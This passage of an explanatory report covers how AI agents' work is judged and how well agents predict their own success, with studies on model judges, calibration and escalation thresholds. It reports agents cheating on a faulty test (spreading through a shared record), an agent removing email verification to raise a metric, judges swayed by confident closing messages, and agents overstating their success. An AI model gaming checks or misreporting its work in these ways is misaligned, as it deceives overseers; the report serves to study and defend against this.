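The error rates also depend on the simulator. Park and Choi built it so that many plausible additions would hurt signups, and different settings would produce different rates. They defend this choice by citing research on website experiments, in which many ideas that experts favour fail to help.

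Real signup figures are also noisier and slower to arrive than simulated ones. An evaluator that required an immediate rise would reject some good changes by chance and block useful maintenance that doesn't affect signups.

An outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, signups rose by seven and the study counted this as an improvement. The model judge rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified signups. Many business owners would consider the judge's decision the better one.

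### Access to evidence and skill in using it

A judge can't detect an error that doesn't change what it reads. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* by planting faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. In one, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, which left its final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with such faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

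Access to tools can also make up for a weaker model. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 trajectories from web research, file and database work, and office software. Some judges could only read the material they received, while others could use tools to search the web or inspect the resulting files and databases. The scores are F1, which combines the share of actual successes a judge finds with the share of its reported successes that are correct.

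| Judge | Reading only | With tools |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best without tools | 75.1 | not tested |

With tools, GPT-5-mini beat every reading-only judge except Gemini 3 Pro. Even the full GPT-5 scored only 61.0 by reading alone. More reasoning helped less than tools did. GPT-5-mini rose to 76.0 at medium effort but fell back to 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek did not improve with more reasoning.

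The trajectory can be good evidence too, because it holds tool results as well as the agent's claims. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared their own evaluator, which works inside the agent's environment, with three others. On personal-assistant tasks such as sending messages and booking events, their evaluator was wrong on 5.3% of the criteria. A judge that read only the trajectory was wrong on 7.6% but cost less than a fifth as much. A judge given a snapshot of the files was wrong on 21.8%, probably because a snapshot is poor evidence of whether the agent sent a message. So a developer may not need live access to the environment if the trajectory records the results that matter.

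A model that judges an agent's work may fail to use the evidence it is given. Advani gave five models full records of agents' runs and asked whether each agent had completed its task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, no model scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the task's exact requirements. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as a sign of success. A simple classifier trained on the wording of past cases scored about 0.83 on new tasks, though it did much worse when Advani moved it between airline and retail work. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

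### Where ordinary tests are enough

Tests are usually enough when someone can state in advance what success looks like and a program can check it. A script can check whether code compiles, a file has the right format or a protected branch still exists without a model's judgment. It also costs less to run than a model, and the agent's arguments can't change its result.

Tests become less adequate as tasks become more open-ended. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on judging coding agents, uses an interactive evaluator to judge the look and feel of a web page, and feedback from users to judge work on everyday requests. For long projects, it argues that no test suite written beforehand can cover all the details that the request leaves open.

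Checking work with Anthropic's browser-using evaluator can be expensive. A single agent built a game-making app that looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. With a planner and the evaluator added, the game worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but approved the work anyway, so a developer had to revise the prompt several times. After Anthropic moved to a stronger model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably. This was one developer's experience, not a controlled study, but it suggests reserving such an evaluator for work the agent often gets wrong.

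### When a weak check teaches other agents to cheat

A faulty test can approve bad work, and the damage may spread if other agents see the approval. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told them not to write code specifically to pass that test and to report any task they couldn't complete.

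When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code. An automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The result varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

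The promise of acceptance led some agents to cheat even without a teammate's example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A better check helped only partly once a cheat was in the record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated, perhaps because the record still contained a method that worked.

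All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. He recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but he hasn't tested that.

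## Can an agent tell when it is likely to fail?

A check at the end of a job is too late to stop the agent from deleting or sending something by mistake. If an agent could estimate its chance of success earlier, the harness could let it continue when its confidence is high and hand the task to a person when it is low. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, but no threshold works unless the agent's confidence tracks its actual chance of success.

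An agent's confidence estimates need two properties, and can have either without the other. Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual success, so an agent that states 80% confidence on a group of tasks should complete 80% of them. Discrimination means that the agent states higher confidence on tasks it will complete than on tasks it will fail.

### Measuring both on ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with these results:

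| Stated confidence | Tasks | Completed | Actual success rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 70% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success across groups of tasks with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For $N$ tasks, with $n_b$ of them in group $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right| = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.9 - 0.6| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.7 - 0.2| = 0.40$$

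where $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average confidence and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of its tasks that the agent completed. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Here, four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher figure in 12 pairs, the figures are equal in 10, and the failure has the higher figure in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

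If the harness escalates tasks when the agent's confidence is below 50%, it escalates none of these, although the agent fails six. A developer who knows the agent's record could replace 90% with 60% and 70% with 20%. The ECE then falls to zero, while the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the tasks hasn't changed. The harness now escalates five tasks, four of which the agent would have failed.

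An agent that completes four in ten tasks and states 40% confidence on every one would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, and the harness would escalate every task. Rescaling an agent's stated confidence using its past results can correct calibration, but it can't make that confidence better at distinguishing tasks the agent will complete from tasks it will fail.

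### Three coding agents predict their own success

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues measured both properties in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and hidden tests determined whether each patch, or set of code changes, worked.

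A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It had read-only access and couldn't run the tests. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it read the trajectory so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch with a prompt that asked either whether the patch was correct or what was wrong with it. The study therefore tests how well a model predicts the success of another copy of itself.

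The table gives the average predicted chance of success, with the AUROC in brackets:

| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
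| After the work, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, search for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

In the ordinary review, each model predicted at least twice its actual success rate. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

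Discrimination was weak too. For all three models, it was slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information in the review, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even for Claude, with the largest gap, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily (0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

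During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points against 38). A harness that escalated when confidence fell would therefore have interrupted good runs about as often as bad ones. Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but that figure is imprecise because Gemini completed only 22 tasks.

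Using a different model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident, whether they reviewed their own patches or each other's. Both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

### What changed when the reviewer looked for bugs

The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a patch added one line to make a library catalogue return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function would still drop the field, and the patch did fail. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23 because the reviewer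 took nearly twice as many steps.

The more expensive bug-finding prompt helped GPT very little. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones, so GPT became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Its estimates were still 26 points too high. Kaddour and colleagues then applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews. This method fits a curve to known outcomes and uses it to convert stated confidence into a corrected probability. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01.

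Platt scaling keeps the order of the estimates, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. Despite the 0.01, the corrected estimates are still little help in deciding which patches need a person's attention.

The bug-finding prompt lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A useful review should lower estimates more for failing patches, but neither difference was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.18 and 0.09). The overconfidence is well established for these models on these tasks, but the ranking of methods by how well they distinguish working patches from failing ones is not.

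### Are newer models better?

Developers have since replaced all three models. Later studies cover newer ones but use different tasks and questions, so their results can't show a trend.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was a 62% chance of success, but it solved nine, or 10%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51.

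Its AUROC, however, was 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. With limited computing time, the ratings would have been useful for choosing which conjectures to try first, but not as probabilities of success. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that selects problems by its own estimates will tend to select those whose chances it has overestimated. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used the same argument.

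Forecasts for more ordinary work were more accurate. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. One gave itself an 88% chance of succeeding at a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts.

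GLM-5.2's smaller gap partly reflects its higher success rate, because a model that completes 73% of its tasks can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. Suvarna and colleagues also report its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark, where forecasting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20.

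Not every new model is overconfident. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. On one program, however, both gave themselves about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The agents were estimating the quality of their work rather than their probability of success, but the results suggest that developers need to fit any correction to the particular model and recheck it after an upgrade.

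### Confidence during a long run

The falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed isn't universal either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This may be because the agents judged themselves, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate observer and told it to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

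In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. After seeing some of their failures, some models (the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5) declined more jobs and earned more. Most of the gain came from being more cautious about all jobs, as they became only slightly better at predicting which ones they would succeed at.

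An agent's confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether the whole run will succeed. If each step in a 20-step task has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all 20 steps will be right in about 36% of runs. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, all 20 steps will be right in 95% of runs. The agent could be perfectly calibrated about its steps in both cases.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and tests four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

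Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in simulated household tasks. A score based only on the length of the run reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1's combined confidence figures. Agents that are stuck tend to keep going, so long runs are often failures. A harness can't use the final length to decide when to stop a run, because that length is available only at the end. But a method that seems to predict failure well may just be measuring length, so developers should compare it with a simple step count.

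### Training confidence against the final outcome

Most earlier training methods rewarded a model for accurate confidence in a single answer or step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used the outcome of the whole task instead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states the probability $c$ that the attempt will eventually succeed. When the attempt ends, the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every step earns a calibration reward of

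$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This reward favours honest estimates. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.35. The training also rewards success and compares several attempts at each task.

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Four versions of the reward reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Training that rewarded only the correct output format left the error at 0.43. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

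Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would therefore have had an ECE near zero.

Discrimination also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

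The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. This is more useful for deciding at the start whether to hand over a task than for noticing that a run has gone wrong. In a second simulated environment, Hathidara found some improvement at telling failed attempts from successful ones, but only in the first few steps. Each version had a single training run, and results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 may not apply to a frontier model given the same training.

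### Reading confidence from the agent's text

Developers can estimate an agent's confidence from its output instead of asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does so from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words throughout a run. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, used a small second model to calculate how unlikely the text of the agent's last three steps was. A simple statistical model then used those measurements to predict whether the next piece of code would run without an error.

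On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, this method reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. When the harness used it to block risky code and make the agent plan again, the share of calls that produced errors fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But the agent completed fewer tasks, 44% instead of 49%, partly because the check blocked some code that would have worked. The larger limitation for safety is that the method predicts only execution errors, and a harmful command may run without causing one.

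### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent asked to "clean up old branches" may be almost certain that its delete command will work but not know which branches the user meant. A single confidence score can't express both. Matsnev therefore had agents separately report their confidence in the proposed action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. Uncertainty ranged from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 for one missing critical details, and the agent had to ask for clarification if it was 0.5 or higher.

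To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, one for household work and one for shopping. He scored agents by F1, which is high when an agent asks about the incomplete requests and no others. Averaged over five models, the two-number method scored 73% higher on household tasks than asking for a single confidence figure. It scored 36% higher than a version that also kept the agent's earlier confidence figures in its context.

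With the two-number method, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. Across all the tests, average task success fell from 28.6% with one number to 27.0% with two. Matsnev found that the agent sometimes spent so much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear that it gave little thought to the action.

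The second number did not correct the first either. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions remained too high under every method and in every environment, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. A harness could therefore use the request figure to prompt some useful questions, but it would need evidence beyond the agent's own report that an action was safe to take.

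## How confident should an agent be before it acts alone?

Even an agent with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right needs a threshold for acting alone. The simplest rule sets this threshold by comparing the harm a mistake would do with the burden of asking a person.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent has chosen an action and has a probability $p$ of being right. A wrong action costs $c_w$, and a person's review costs a smaller amount, $c_\ell$. A right action costs nothing, and for now the reviewer never makes a mistake. Acting alone then costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, while asking always costs $c_\ell$. Acting is cheaper when

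$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_\ell, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If the loss from an error is 20 times the loss from a review, an agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/20, or 95%. At 97%, the expected loss from acting is 0.6 times the loss from a review, so the agent should act. At 92%, it is 1.6 times, so the agent should ask for a review.

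Now suppose the agent overstates its confidence by five points. When its true chance is 92%, it reports 97% and acts when it should ask. It makes the same mistake whenever its true chance is between 90% and 95%, and at 90% acting costs twice as much as a review. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that, in general, a constant bias $\mu$ lowers the effective threshold by $\mu$, and the average cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. Kaddour and colleagues found much larger gaps, of 34 to 55 points, in ordinary reviews of coding work.

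The threshold can also differ between two answers to the same question. This kind of rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) apply it to a program that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. For illustration, they count a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is never wrong, the program needs to be 99% confident to declare a day safe without review, but only 67% confident to declare it too warm. A branch-cleaning agent has a similar imbalance, because wrongly deleting a branch can destroy a colleague's work, while wrongly keeping one leaves some clutter.

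Very high thresholds are hard to apply well. Yu and colleagues built a risk estimator that ranked likely errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). But the estimator sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% when the program's own confidence was used, and the average daily loss, measured in reviews, was higher (0.57 against 0.42). To decide whether a day was safe, the estimator had to distinguish error risks just below 1% from those just above, with only 1,195 examples to learn from.

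### The thresholds that models already use

An agent has a confidence threshold for acting alone even if nobody sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, using records of hotel bookings, loan decisions, film ratings and judgements of whether online comments were toxic. Each model first predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate it. The prompt included a hint of known accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. They varied the hint's accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

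The last column below uses the break-even formula in reverse to find the ratio of error cost to review cost at which each threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error, in reviews |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
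| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint were certain to be right. The figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to noisy data. The prompts gave no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts alone much more readily with the same prompt. Larger models didn't consistently have higher or lower thresholds than smaller ones.

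DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. A model that rarely escalates without a hint behaves as if it expects to be right. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

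### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold for acting alone at 75%. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the hint's accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
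| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning allowed | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning allowed | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

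Fine-tuning worked even better. The experimenters trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with one. The trained model made the correct choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

That success depended on the hint. Without it, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted four times as heavily as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training taught the model to apply the rule, which a harness could do with one line of code, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. An agent on a real task seldom has a hint that supplies that estimate.

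### Letting the harness apply the threshold

Models told only the penalties adjust their behavior much less. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 19 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is at least 95% confident. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models answered nearly every question at every penalty level, even on very hard exams.

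The experimenters also applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. On the hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models improved, and GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Enforcing the threshold made the decisions consistent with the models' stated confidence, but that confidence was still too high.

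Models can err towards caution too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to answer factual questions only above a given confidence. At 80% confidence, it declined about half the time even when the threshold was 46%. Confidence does affect what models do. When the experimenters raised or lowered a confidence signal inside another model, Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions it declined ranged from 7% to 67%. A threshold written in a prompt therefore influences the decision but doesn't determine it. A developer who needs a particular threshold should have the harness enforce it, using confidence figures corrected against past results.

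### When the reviewer misses errors

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume throughout that a review always catches the mistake, and their break-even rule depends on this assumption. The following derivation extends their rule and is original to this report.

Suppose the reviewer catches an error with probability $h$. Asking now costs the review plus the errors that get through it, or $c_\ell + (1-p)(1-h)\,c_w$ on average. Acting alone still costs $(1-p)\,c_w$. Acting is cheaper when

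$$(1-p)\,h\,c_w < c_\ell, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{h\,c_w}$$

This version assumes that the agent knows its true chance of being right and that $h$ is the same for every error, regardless of the agent's confidence or how many reviews the person has already done. It also assumes that a caught error causes no loss beyond the review itself and that the reviewer never rejects a correct action. If reviewers sometimes reject correct actions, asking is less worthwhile and the threshold is even lower.

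The table below assumes that an error costs 20 times as much as a review. The last column shows the expected cost of asking for a review when the agent has a 90% chance of being right. Acting alone at that confidence has an expected cost of 2.0 reviews.

| Chance of catching an error ($h$) | Threshold for acting alone | Average cost of asking at 90%, in reviews |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 95% | 1.0 |
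| 0.5 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 0.136 | 63% | 2.7 |

The lowest value is the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers caught in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

A worse reviewer means the agent should act alone more often, even though the action is no safer. At the 63% threshold, the expected loss is equivalent to 7.4 reviews whether the agent acts or asks, because the review prevents so little harm. The formula compares only these two options, and here both are bad. A developer would do better to block the action, make it reversible or give the reviewer better information. If $h$ falls to 5%, the threshold reaches zero, and asking is never worthwhile at this ratio.

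The weakest assumption is that $h$ is constant, because each question an agent asks may make the reviewer less attentive to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. In one version, the reviewer was perfect for 25 reviews and then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of those ran without review. The result follows from the assumed decline in attention, and Turan didn't measure real reviewers. But it shows how a threshold that is right for a single action can be too high when one reviewer has to check many.

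The formula also assumes that the reviewer inspects the agent's proposal, as at an approval prompt. If the agent instead hands over the whole decision, the reviewer may get wrong what the agent would have got right. Yu and colleagues model this second case. When all errors are equally bad, their rule is to act alone if $p > a - c_\ell/c_w$, where $a$ is the reviewer's accuracy. If one error counts as much as 20 reviews and the reviewer is right half the time, the threshold is 45%, compared with 90% for a reviewer who inspects proposals and catches half of all errors. In their river data, review began to improve accuracy when the reviewer's accuracy reached somewhere between 90% and 95%. This fits their prediction that the reviewer must be more accurate than the program on the same days, when the program was right 93% of the time.

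### Why a long task is a stopping problem

In a long task, the agent can also put off its decision while it keeps working and learns more. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the agent must weigh the value of more evidence against the disadvantages of waiting for it.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works this out for a small "junior" model that can hand its task to a stronger "senior" model. As the junior writes, it updates its estimate $b$ of the chance that its finished answer will be right. Each further step costs $\kappa$, handing over costs $\gamma$, and a wrong final answer costs $L$. The senior is right with probability $q$. At the last step, the junior should hand over if $b$ is below $q - \gamma/L$, which has the same form as the rule for handing a decision to a fallible person. Before that, the lowest expected cost from step $t$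 onwards is

$$V_t(b) = \min\big\{\,\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \mid B_t = b]\,\big\}$$

The first term is the cost of handing over now. The second is the cost of taking one more step and then choosing again with an updated estimate, $B_{t+1}$.

Shaikh's simulation shows how much this second option matters. The task has 40 steps, and the senior is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.002 for each step and 0.15 for handing over. A rule that compares only handing over now with finishing alone starts with a threshold of 83%, so the junior hands over if its chance of success is lower than that. The junior begins with a 60% chance, so under this rule it hands over most tasks after a single step. The best policy keeps the threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, where it rises to 75%. The penalty for each extra step is so small that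 the junior should hand over early only when failure is nearly certain.

### What Shaikh proved and what he tested

Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on $b$, although the threshold may rise or fall as the task goes on. The proof assumes that, for a given eventual outcome, each step's evidence is independent of the others, which isn't true of real model output. He also proves a limit on the harm from miscalibration when the junior uses the simpler comparison between handing over now and finishing alone. At the break-even threshold, miscalibration adds a cost of at most $L$ times the average error in $b$. If a wrong answer costs as much as 20 reviews and the estimate is off by five percentage points on average, the added cost is at most one review per decision.

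In the simulation, the best policy reached 96.0% accuracy while handing over 40% of tasks, and the simpler rule reached 93.4% while handing over 68%. But a constant threshold, tuned in advance, reached 95.8% at the same cost as the best policy, so the full calculation added almost no accuracy. Overconfidence had a far larger effect. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

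The test on real models was much narrower. Shaikh used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 short programming tasks, with 1.5 billion parameters for the junior and 7 billion for the senior. The junior solved 62% of the tasks and the senior 81%. Accuracy rose to 75% when the junior handed over tasks on which its estimated chance of success, based on the probabilities of its words, fell below a constant threshold. This method generated about as many words and symbols as running the junior alone, whereas letting the junior finish before deciding took 41% more. This count treats the two models' output as equally expensive, which makes any method that relies on the larger one look more efficient than it is.

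Shaikh used only a constant threshold, so the test leaves out the policy that the theory is about. The test also shows a weakness in treating $q$ as fixed. The senior solved only 56% of the tasks that the junior failed, since tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The estimate of success was barely better than chance at the start (AUROC 0.51) and rose to 0.76 by the end, so stopping early meant relying on weaker evidence.

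The study also doesn't include a human reviewer or an action that does harm before the final answer. In Shaikh's model only the final answer can be wrong, so waiting has little downside. An agent with tools can cause its most serious harm halfway through a task. It can usually wait safely by reading files or listing branches, but an irreversible deletion is more like the last step, because no later evidence can change the outcome. This suggests letting an agent investigate freely while its confidence is low, and applying the full threshold just before a call that it can't undo.

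Asking a person needn't end the agent's work either. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person to answer their questions. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask for it or do other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. After two failures, the next has a 10% chance. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the fact first. But its question also delays other agents' questions, so no threshold based on one agent's uncertainty can be best for all of them. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took these delays into account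 cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask, although the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

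## Do agents ask for missing information at the right moment?

As in the branch-cleanup request, an agent can be sure of its command and still lack a fact that only the user has. Testing the command on a copy or handing the job to a stronger model can settle doubts about ability, but neither reveals which branches the user meant. Most tests of an agent's confidence use tasks with complete instructions, so they don't show whether the agent notices when such a fact is missing.

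### A test in which guessing fails

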